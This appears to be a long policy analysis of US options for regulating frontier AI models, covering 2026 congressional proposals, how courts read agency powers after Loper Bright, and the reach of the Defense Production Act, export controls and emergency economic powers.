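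Without an agreed test, regulation can start with a broad duty and add the details later. Jonas Schuett, another founder of the Legal Priorities Project, described this approach with Anderljung and others in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). They compared high-level principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to follow a named testing protocol. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date quickly and can encourage box-ticking. They recommended starting with principles, having regulators watch closely how companies apply them, and turning the methods that work into rules.

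For the imaginary model, a principle would require the company to take reasonable precautions against the virus risk and explain them to a regulator. A later rule might name the biology tests and the score at which the company must add safeguards. This approach is weakest early on, before there are specific rules, because it depends on how well the regulator can tell a good explanation from a bad one. The government therefore needs experts from the first day.

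Radical optionality starts from the need for experts. In their summary for LawAI, Winter and Bullock accept that safety and innovation sometimes conflict, but argue that many policies would make AI much safer without slowing innovation much, and that governments should adopt those aggressively. They assume that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, that a technology so important to national security will need some government oversight, and that the necessary institutions will take years to build. If they are right, a government that waits for proof of danger before building those institutions will have nobody able to act on it.

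The strategy would build most of what a licensing agency needs without requiring anyone to get a license. That makes it attractive to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, but it leaves open when to stop preparing and start restricting. Amodei argued in the June essay that it was time to start restricting. Safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on measures that preserve options, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, because nothing more seemed possible. Amodei wrote that these measures "are not enough". Winter and Bullock could reply that their essay asks for much more than transparency, including new legal powers. But supporters of radical optionality still need to say what evidence should prompt officials to use those powers.

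The LawAI working paper on automated compliance proposes an "automatability trigger", under which rules adopted now would take effect only once AI makes compliance cheap. The paper presents this as a possible compromise between supporters of regulation, who would agree to wait, and opponents, who would commit to the rules now. Nobody knows how fast AI will improve, so a fixed starting date would be a gamble, while the trigger ties the start to that progress. The paper also argues that an AI that can do the compliance work is probably advanced enough to need regulating, and that low costs would protect small companies.

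Even with the 1% error rates in the sample export rule, most alarms could be false. If 1 in 1,000 models is dangerous, a tool that tests 100,000 models would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag 999 harmless ones, so about ten of every eleven alarms would be false. The sample rule requires the tool to produce a summary that a person can review, but with so many false alarms, the review might cost more than the $10,000 test.

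Some safety measures also don't become less burdensome as AI improves. The paper's example is a rule that makes a company wait several months before distributing a model's weights. Better software doesn't shorten that wait, or the time needed for work that only human testers can do. The trigger therefore suits paperwork and standardized tests much better than a pause before release. It also relies on danger and the ability to automate compliance growing together, but a model could become good at designing viruses before any tool can reliably detect that ability.

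### The 2026 proposals

By the summer of 2026, members of Congress were writing bills to require government checks before release. The White House's voluntary testing program, under Executive Order 14409, already let companies submit models up to 30 days before release. Senator Warner's July bill would make government access compulsory. It defines a frontier model by its capabilities instead of computing power. The definition covers any model that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. It therefore includes small models that are dangerous, but a company may not know whether the law applies until it has tested its model.

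The bill's penalties need revision. A company that skips the 21 days of access would pay at least $100,000 for each day its model is available without the NSA's "voluntary security guidance", so the fine could keep growing while the company waits for the NSA to write that guidance. Before suing, the attorney general must give the company seven days to fix the violation by withdrawing the model and handing it to the NSA, but a company that has published its weights cannot withdraw them. The bill also requires companies to register their models but sets no specific fine for failing to do so.

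The FRONTIER Act relies on emergency orders instead of a check on every model. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. The only licenses in the bill are for independent assessors. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk at one of the largest developers would have 72 hours to refer the case to the secretary.

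This arrangement barely disrupts ordinary business, and officials can use it before a model is released. But they must already know about the danger and be able to show that it is imminent. For the imaginary model, a disputed test result might not be enough.

In September, Republicans John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, were negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would give the government a broader power. The bill would impose a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions, and developers would have to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Reuters' *US Senators Mull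 Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might also get the power to ask a company for proof that it was taking reasonable steps.

The draft combined a broad principle with a power to block releases, so a company could release its model unless officials stopped it. The negotiators had not settled how strong the blocking power should be or who would run the safety tests. Who runs the tests may matter more, since officials who depend on a company's own results will rarely have grounds to block its model. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had raised concerns in public. She later released her own framework. On September 10, a bill had seemed possible within a week. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold,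 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29.

On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass another AI safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, and Warner promised to keep pushing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz had spent the month negotiating a draft that included a power to block releases, so the objection doesn't show that Cruz opposes AI safety legislation in general. The objection also doesn't show how the Senate would have voted.

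Amodei (2026) published the most detailed plan from a company, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30. It proposes five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. The law would also limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

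Under this plan, the government could block a model's training and internal use as well as its sale. Amodei wants "a well-defined administrative process" for these decisions so that they aren't arbitrary or secret (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). If the law forbids release until the mandatory tests are finished, a slow tester could hold up a model indefinitely, and the plan would work like a license even though it is written as a power to block. Any bill based on the plan should set a deadline for the testers and state what happens if they miss it.

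To limit self-improvement, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report. Amodei acknowledges that 14 days is much shorter than the proposed legal minimum, but argues that even a short wait gives researchers time to study a model. To keep China from catching up during the delays, the essay recommends tighter controls on chips and better security for model weights.

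Anthropic would be among the companies the law regulates, so the worry about regulatory capture applies to its plan too. But the plan includes terms that a company seeking protection would normally avoid. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses passages under which complying with the law would not shield a developer from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who favors much stricter safety measures, still considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". AI companies also disagree about checks before release. The framework Anthropic published in June would let the government block or reverse a release, whereas the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block one.

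Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, described one of the more radical plans, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and their leaders have promised to make AI legislation a priority. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia, told Stanton that President Trump would veto whatever they passed, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

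## How courts read agency powers after Loper Bright

Without a new law, an agency that wanted to require checks before an AI model's release would have to find the power in an existing statute. Those statutes use broad words such as "unfair", and it is often unclear whether such a word covers an untested AI model. For forty years, courts usually accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, but since Loper Bright in June 2024 they have had to decide for themselves what the statute means.

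### Chevron's two steps

Chevron deference takes its name from a 1984 Supreme Court case about air pollution. The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under President Reagan read that phrase to mean a whole plant, so a company could install polluting equipment without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. Environmentalists argued that each piece of equipment was a source. The Court upheld the EPA's reading without deciding that it was the best one.

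Courts then reviewed agencies' readings of statutes in two steps. A judge first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question. If it had, the agency had to follow that answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge accepted any reasonable reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI gives an example of Chevron deference in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024). Congress let the Energy Department set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and the department applied them to motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers argued that motors above one horsepower weren't small. The court found the word ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won.

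Under Chevron deference, courts presumed that when Congress left a gap in a statute, it wanted the agency to fill it, because agencies know the subject and answer to an elected president. The doctrine helped whichever administration was in power. In the 1984 Chevron case, that administration wanted less regulation.

### The court's own reading

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for the government observers on their boats. The statute allowed observers but did not clearly require these companies to pay for them. Lower courts upheld the rule under *Chevron*. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and sent the dispute back. The vote was 6–3 in one of the two combined cases and 6–2 in the other, in which Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson took no part.

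Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the APA, which tells courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". He reasoned that every statute has a best reading and that judges must find it whether or not an agency is involved. In the motor case, a judge would now have to decide whether a three-horsepower motor is small.

Judges can still find an agency's reading of a statute persuasive, but they can also reject it. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), the reading's weight depends on how thorough and well reasoned it is and whether the agency has been consistent. It may be especially useful if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the statute, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, point to a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court confirmed that judges generally review an agency's reading afresh. An agency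 applying a decades-old statute to AI for the first time can offer expertise at best, and will have no record of consistent interpretation.

Congress can also leave a choice to an agency by telling it to define a term or fill in the details of a program, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". If the best reading of the statute is that the agency has discretion, the court checks only that the agency stayed within the limits and gave good reasons, as in *State Farm*. Under *Chevron*, an unclear word was enough to give the agency that discretion, but now the court has to find that Congress granted it.

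After Loper Bright, courts still defer to agencies on facts and on policy choices that Congress left to them. A court would generally accept an agency's finding that a model can guide an amateur through making a virus if the evidence supported it, but would decide for itself the legal question of whether a statute about dangerous products covers that model. Past decisions that upheld agency actions under Chevron remain binding. The ruling doesn't affect how state courts read California's or New York's frontier laws. Because Roberts relied on the APA instead of the Constitution, Congress could restore Chevron by statute, although Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch think Chevron was also unconstitutional.

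### Whether AI is a special case

Bullock wrote in May 2024, a month before the ruling, when most commentators expected the Supreme Court to overturn Chevron. At oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan had used AI as an example of what agencies would struggle to regulate without Chevron. Bullock agreed that AI could be among the areas most affected. Courts had deferred most readily on technical subjects that change quickly, so the loss of deference would affect an AI regulator more than most. Statutes that predate a technology also leave many gaps when agencies apply them to it, and Chevron had let agencies fill those gaps. Bullock expected agencies to lose more cases and, out of caution, to issue fewer and less ambitious rules.

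Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, published *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* a few days after the decision. He accepted that agencies might find it harder to apply existing law to AI but thought the effect would take years to appear and might be smaller than some people forecast. The Supreme Court had not relied on Chevron since 2016. Agencies could also avoid the issue by using guidance, recommendations and private requests to companies, which rarely end up in court. Ball thought the decision was correct but considered government by informal request worse than Chevron.

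Historical evidence gives some support to the view that Loper Bright will have small effects. In *Deference Realities*, Stiglitz (2026) used language models to analyze about 500,000 published federal appeals and Supreme Court cases going back to 1875, and found that agencies did not consistently win more often after courts adopted more deferential rules, including Chevron. Stiglitz suggests that busy judges tend to accept an agency's view in routine cases whatever the doctrine, and that any doctrine is flexible enough for judges to reach the result they want in the few cases they care about.

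Despite this, deference may still matter. As Stiglitz acknowledges, agencies may try bolder readings when they expect deference, which would keep their win rate about the same. If agencies abandon their riskier rules after Loper Bright, they could keep winning in court while regulating less, as Bullock predicted.

The most detailed count since the ruling, *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), comes from the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favors strong regulation. It covers 91 cases from the first 14 months and counts an agency win whenever the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, even if the court struck down the rule for another reason.

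| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier precedent under Chevron settled it | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading of an unclear statute | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

Agencies won more often under Chevron. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) found that appeals courts upheld 71% of 1,558 agency readings of statutes from 2003 to 2013. Agencies won almost 25 percentage points more often when courts applied Chevron deference than when they did not. The 57% win rate since Loper Bright is close to the earlier rate without deference.

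The two counts cover different courts and kinds of cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The newer sample has only 91 cases, so chance alone could move the total by about ten points in either direction. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) reports that courts cited Loper Bright more than 400 times in the first six months after the decision, but in most of those cases they evidently did little more than mention it. Agencies probably wrote many of the disputed rules while Chevron still applied, and they may win more often once they adapt.

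Both sides have a stake in how the numbers look. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation employs Mulvey, the fishing companies' lead lawyer. Its *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) presents the decline as what the decision was supposed to achieve. In Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*, a Justice Department tax lawyer called agencies' win rates "pretty consistent." According to Lucero's *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (2026), a department attorney said in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, a description that would also fit a 57% win rate.

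Ball's forecast looks right for agencies in general, which still win most of their cases. Bullock was concerned specifically about agencies that stretch old statutes to cover new technology. Such agencies usually have no helpful precedent and often no clear grant of discretion. Agencies won 31 of the 68 cases (46%) in which they had neither. None of these studies covers AI separately, but an agency planning a frontier AI rule probably faces odds closer to 46% than to 57%, and worse if the rule is very ambitious.

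### Major questions and the tariff ruling

An ambitious rule also faces the major questions doctrine. When an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance, courts expect Congress to have granted it clearly. In 2022 the Supreme Court refused to read a duty to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" as permission for a vaccine mandate covering 84 million Americans. The next year it refused to read a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules as permission to cancel $430 billion of debt.

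The major questions doctrine has no fixed dollar threshold. Judges also consider whether the agency has ever used the statute this way and whether the claimed power would transform its role. Even under Chevron, courts did not defer to agencies on questions this large. The doctrine can therefore defeat a rule that would otherwise have survived under either Chevron or Loper Bright.

The largest test so far was about tariffs that President Trump imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets a president "regulate ... importation" to deal with a foreign threat. The government collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

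All six justices in the majority agreed that a power to regulate imports doesn't include a power to tax them. Roberts wrote that when Congress lets a president set tariffs, it does so explicitly and with limits. By the same reasoning, an agency with power to regulate AI companies couldn't tax their training runs unless Congress said so.

Only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Roberts in also relying on the major questions doctrine. Kagan, Jackson and Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The doctrine therefore lacked a majority in its highest-stakes case yet, and The Regulatory Review concluded that it now looks "more tenuous". But The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026) noted that four opinions endorsed the doctrine in different ways.

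For a rule about American AI companies, the second assessment is the better guide. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent, which Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito joined, argued for a foreign affairs exception to the major questions doctrine. An exception makes sense only if the doctrine applies to other subjects, so six justices seem to accept some version of it for domestic rules. They might disagree about a restriction on exporting model weights. Roberts rejected any exception for emergencies, but he rejected the foreign affairs exception only for tariffs.

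### One rule under three doctrines

Suppose the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues a rule declaring it an unfair practice to release a frontier model without certain safety tests. Some of the tests check whether the model leaks customers' payment details, and others check whether it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The FTC estimates that an untested model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic that kills a million people.

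Since 1938 the Federal Trade Commission Act has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A later amendment lets the FTC issue rules that define unfair practices "with specificity" and set requirements to prevent them. In 1994 Congress narrowed "unfair" to practices that cause, or are likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

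Under Chevron, a judge would first find that Congress hadn't addressed safety tests for AI. The dispute over the virus tests would then depend on the meaning of "likely". The FTC would argue that the size of the harm matters as well as its probability, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths is an expected 1,000 deaths. That reading is arguably reasonable, so the FTC would probably win on both sets of tests. However, in a 2016 preliminary order in *LabMD v. FTC*, a data security case, a federal appeals court doubted that "likely" could include something with a low probability.

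*Loper Bright* changes the result for the virus tests. The judge now has to choose the best meaning of "likely", and in ordinary English a 1 in 1,000 chance isn't likely. Many victims of an epidemic would never have used the model, so they may not count as its "consumers". The FTC would get little help from *Skidmore*, because the agency's expertise is in fraud and data security and its reading of the statute would be new.

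The FTC's best reply is that Congress expressly told it to define unfair practices, and agencies usually win when the statute gives them discretion. In *Mayfield v. United States Department of Labor* (2024), an appeals court considered a statute that lets the Labor Department "define and delimit" which managers and professionals are exempt from overtime pay. The court upheld the department's minimum salary for the exemption but warned that the department's rules can't replace the statute's own terms, HR Dive reported. The FTC could likewise specify which practices meet the 1994 test, but it couldn't change the test. The payment tests would probably survive because leaked card numbers are a familiar consumer injury.

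Under the major questions doctrine, the FTC would emphasize the low cost of testing. If 20 models a year each needed $10 million of tests, the rule would cost $200 million a year, compared with $430 billion for the student loan plan. A developer would answer that the rule matters more because it would let the FTC decide whether general-purpose AI can go on sale. The FTC has never claimed that power under the 1938 language, and Congress spent much of 2026 arguing about whether to give it to anyone. If the court agreed, it would look for clear authorization from Congress, and "unfair" is too vague to provide it. The virus-testing requirement would then fail even if the court accepted the FTC's reading of "likely".

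| | Payment data tests | Virus tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chevron | FTC probably wins | FTC probably wins, with some doubt about "likely" |
| Loper Bright | FTC probably wins | FTC probably loses |
| Major questions | Doctrine probably doesn't apply | FTC probably loses, even with the better reading |

The FTC's authority is therefore weakest for the catastrophic risks that most concern supporters of frontier AI regulation. A majority of justices might not need the major questions doctrine to strike down the virus tests, just as six justices didn't need it to strike down the tariffs.

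### Words that would let an agency define "frontier model"

New legislation could avoid much of this uncertainty. Under Loper Bright, Congress can still let agencies define statutory terms. One example in Roberts's opinion is a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and leaves the meaning of that phrase to the regulator. Aspen Digital, a policy program, overstated the ruling in *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) when it advised lawmakers that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies.

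Bullock had recommended this approach before the ruling, using "frontier model" as an example. Congress could define the term in roughly three ways. It could define a frontier model as "a highly capable general-purpose AI model" without further detail. An agency might decide that this covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but a court could choose a different meaning. Congress could put the 10^26 threshold in the statute, which is clear but leaves the agency unable to change the number. Or it could define a frontier model "as the Secretary of Commerce defines that term by regulation". A court would then ask only whether the Secretary's definition was within the limits of the statute and well reasoned.

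One speaker in the Thomson Reuters report said that a general power to make rules doesn't by itself lead courts to defer to an agency, but a power that gives the agency some discretion can. If Congress copied New York's sentence authorizing its office "to adopt rules and regulations", it should also add a specific power to define the term.

The statute should also say that the agency may revise the definition. An agency can amend its own regulations (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023, *Defining "Frontier AI"*), but not an act of Congress. The Center for Data Innovation pointed out that the European Commission, unlike California's Department of Technology, can change the thresholds in the EU's AI Act itself. Even with that power, a regulator may struggle to keep such criteria current, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned, partly because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software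 around the model and the computing power used to run it.

A workable clause could combine a fixed starting point with a power to change it:

"Frontier model" means a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one that meets another definition the Secretary adopts by regulation. The Secretary shall review the definition every year and may revise it as the Secretary considers appropriate to cover the most capable models, taking into account training compute, measured capabilities and the burden on developers.

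The fixed number would let the law work from the first day. The words "adopts by regulation", "may revise" and "considers appropriate" would give the Secretary discretion, while "the most capable models" would set a limit that a court can enforce and help answer the objection that Congress has given away too much of its power. A court would probably let the Secretary raise the threshold to 10^27 if cheaper chips had brought ordinary models above the old one, but it would probably reject a definition that covered a hospital's scheduling software.

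This clause would settle which models the law covers but not what the Secretary could do about them. The Secretary would need separate authority to require safety tests or block a release, and the major questions doctrine is a good reason for Congress to state those powers explicitly.

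## What existing statutes let the government do about frontier AI

Until Congress passes such a clause, officials who want to oversee frontier models have to use statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. LawAI published the fullest survey of those statutes, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, in July 2024. In it, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues concluded that a full program to track and license advanced chips, the training of frontier models and their release would almost certainly need new legislation.

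They still looked for statutes that could do part of the job and deliberately included some unlikely ones. They thought five were particularly promising: the Defense Production Act (DPA), export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal money, and the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They ranked the statutes by how useful each was likely to be for overseeing AI, and separately rated how likely officials were to use each one. They declined to estimate the odds in court, which would depend on the details of each order, so a high rank does not mean that courts would uphold a statute's use.

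Whether officials use these statutes also depends on who is in office. President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The order left the older statutes intact, so a later president could still try to use them against a company like the imaginary one above, whose new model might help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

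### Demanding information under the Defense Production Act

Since passing the Defense Production Act in 1950, Congress has widened the act's definition of "national defense" to include energy production, space, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. But in 1953 it let several of the act's original powers lapse, including the power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. So the president can use the act to tell a company whose orders to fill first, but not to take over its data centers.

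Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as needed to carry out the act. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally uses this power to survey industries that matter to the military. In November 2026 BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organizations on barriers to 3D printing in defense production, Newsroom America reported.

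BIS could send similar questions to the imaginary company about its virus tests, its training runs and how it protects its model's weights. It could also ask chipmakers and cloud providers about their largest customers. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) describes how the Biden administration required AI companies to report safety test results on this basis. But section 705 gives BIS no power to stop a release, whatever the answers show.

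Critics of the Biden administration's reporting requirement argued that the Defense Production Act (DPA) is about increasing production and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues considered both arguments legally dubious. A better objection is that section 705 covers only information needed to carry out the DPA, including studies of whether American industry can meet defense needs. A one-time survey of AI companies fits that description well, but a permanent duty to report safety tests fits it less well, particularly if the government has no plan to buy, subsidize or prioritize anything.

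Bullock and colleagues also pointed out that earlier surveys each covered a single point in time, and that President George H.W. Bush had complained in 1992 that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into business owners' lives. Bush's remark doesn't bind courts, but since *Loper Bright* judges must decide independently how far the section reaches, and the government would have little history to support a broad reading. The maximum penalty for willfully refusing to answer is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, so refusing is a greater risk to executives than to the company's finances.

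### Letting competitors cooperate

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president arrange "voluntary agreements and plans of action" among companies for the national defense. A company that follows an approved agreement has a defense against antitrust suits. AI developers could use one to share warnings about dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety tests, or agree on how fast to increase the size of their training runs. Without this antitrust defense, a joint slowdown might look like an illegal agreement to limit competition.

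This makes section 708 more useful in late 2026 than it seemed in 2024. The largest American developers could agree on the slower pace Amodei wants without waiting for Congress, if they were willing and the administration helped. The president must first find that there may be a "direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". President Trump made that finding for munitions supply chains on June 11, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026). The attorney general must also find that a less anticompetitive arrangement wouldn't achieve the same purpose.

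The obvious weakness of a section 708 agreement is that companies can refuse to join. An informal pact doesn't get the section's antitrust defense either. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on September 29 the White House announced an accord with the AI industry, and that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. An accord like this gets the defense only if the government follows the steps in the statute.

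### Deciding who gets chips and whose orders come first

Title I of the DPA contains the act's strongest powers over companies. Under the priorities power, the government can require a company to accept its contract and fill it ahead of others. It could make a cloud provider run the government's virus tests before serving commercial customers, or make a chipmaker deliver to a federal laboratory first. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies used this power to speed up production of masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies.

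The allocations power goes further, letting the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. Bullock and colleagues suggested that the government could, in theory, allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met safety requirements, which would be a partial license to train frontier models. They thought such an aggressive use unlikely and wrote that no administration had used the power since the end of the Cold War.

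In April 2020, however, the Federal Emergency Management Agency allocated certain respirators, surgical masks and gloves to domestic use and barred companies from exporting them without its approval. The order shows that Title I can restrict sales as well as increase production. But its purpose was to keep scarce goods available to Americans, while an AI order would restrict a product because it was dangerous.

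Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Advanced chips might meet that test, but a finished model probably isn't scarce, since its owner can copy it at almost no cost. Title I therefore suits rationing computing power better than stopping the imaginary company's release.

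The government came close to testing Title I on an AI company in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argued that whether the government could legally do this depended on what it demanded. An order to deliver an existing model looks much like an ordinary priority order, but an order to train a different model doesn't, because the Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. The regulations also let a company reject an order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were such terms.

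No court had to rule on the threat, because by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped it and moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, Lawfare reported. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the DPA against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

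Title III of the act is less coercive. It lets the president offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, and the government can attach conditions to the money. For example, a chip company might have to report its large sales in return for help with a new factory. Recent administrations have used Title III freely. In October 2026 President Trump announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) criticized the act as "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". A president could cite this history to support subsidies for chips, but a refinery subsidy is poor precedent for restricting an AI model.

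### The act's expiry date

When LawAI published its memorandum, most of the DPA was due to expire in September 2025. It did, and Congress revived it in November until January 30, 2026. The annual defense act then extended it to September 30, and a stopgap funding bill extended it again to December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The president signed the stopgap bill in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In the first week of December 2026, the DPA, the government's most promising statute for frontier AI, had only days left unless Congress renewed it again.

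Some of the act's powers would survive a lapse. Section 708 is permanent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) noted, so companies could still make voluntary agreements. Section 705, which lets the government demand information, is not on the list of permanent provisions, although its wording extends it for two years after the act ends. A company that received such a demand during a lapse would have a reasonable argument for refusing.

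A bill to renew the act until September 2031 passed the House Financial Services Committee 41–0 in April 2026. It would let the president use the priorities power only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service expected this to limit the president's discretion. The limit might not matter much for AI, because presidents declare national emergencies easily and courts rarely question them, but a president would have to say publicly that AI had become an emergency.

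### Export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already runs a licensing regime under the Export Administration Regulations, which require companies to get permission before sending certain goods, software or technical data abroad. The Commerce Control List names more than 3,000 such items, including advanced AI chips bound for China. "Export" can even include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States.

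BIS could add model weights to the list and require the imaginary company to get a license before sending a copy to a foreign data center. Bullock and colleagues predicted more use of export controls for AI, and in a January 2025 rule BIS did add the unpublished weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May it announced that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it.

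The regulations also restrict some uses of items that aren't on the list. An exporter needs a license if it has reason to suspect that a product will help someone build missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A related rule forbids Americans to "support" such weapons programs without a license, which includes any work that "you know may assist or benefit" them. BIS could warn the imaginary company that selling access to customers in a particular country would break this rule. The company would then need a license even if its model wasn't on any list.

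These warnings, known as "is informed" letters, take effect immediately, without public comment. BIS used one in August 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling certain chips to China and Russia without a license. After BIS issued a broader rule that October, Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay within the limits, and in October 2023 BIS restricted the new versions too. No other part of the government has shown that it can regulate AI hardware so quickly.

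The largest gap, which acting quickly doesn't close, is that the regulations generally exempt software and data that someone has "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The imaginary company may need a license to send its weights to one foreign customer, but it probably doesn't need one to post them online for everyone, even though posting them would be more dangerous if the model could help make a virus.

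BIS wrote the exemption into its own regulations and could try to narrow it. It would face a First Amendment challenge, because courts in the 1990s ruled against export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. Bullock and colleagues thought the government might do better with weights, which instruct a computer but mean nothing to a human reader. A company could also argue that Congress authorized controls on exports, not on publication at home. Even if BIS won on both points, it could not control a company that sold access only to Americans.

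### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute in the tariff case, also requires a foreign connection. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad, and can then "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. According to a count cited by Bullock and colleagues, presidents had relied mainly or only on IEEPA for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act.

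The government could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to make foreign AI companies meet security standards before selling to Americans. It could also require American AI companies to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any that might be training a powerful model. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they couldn't import. The department had not finalized it when Trump revoked Biden's AI order a year later.

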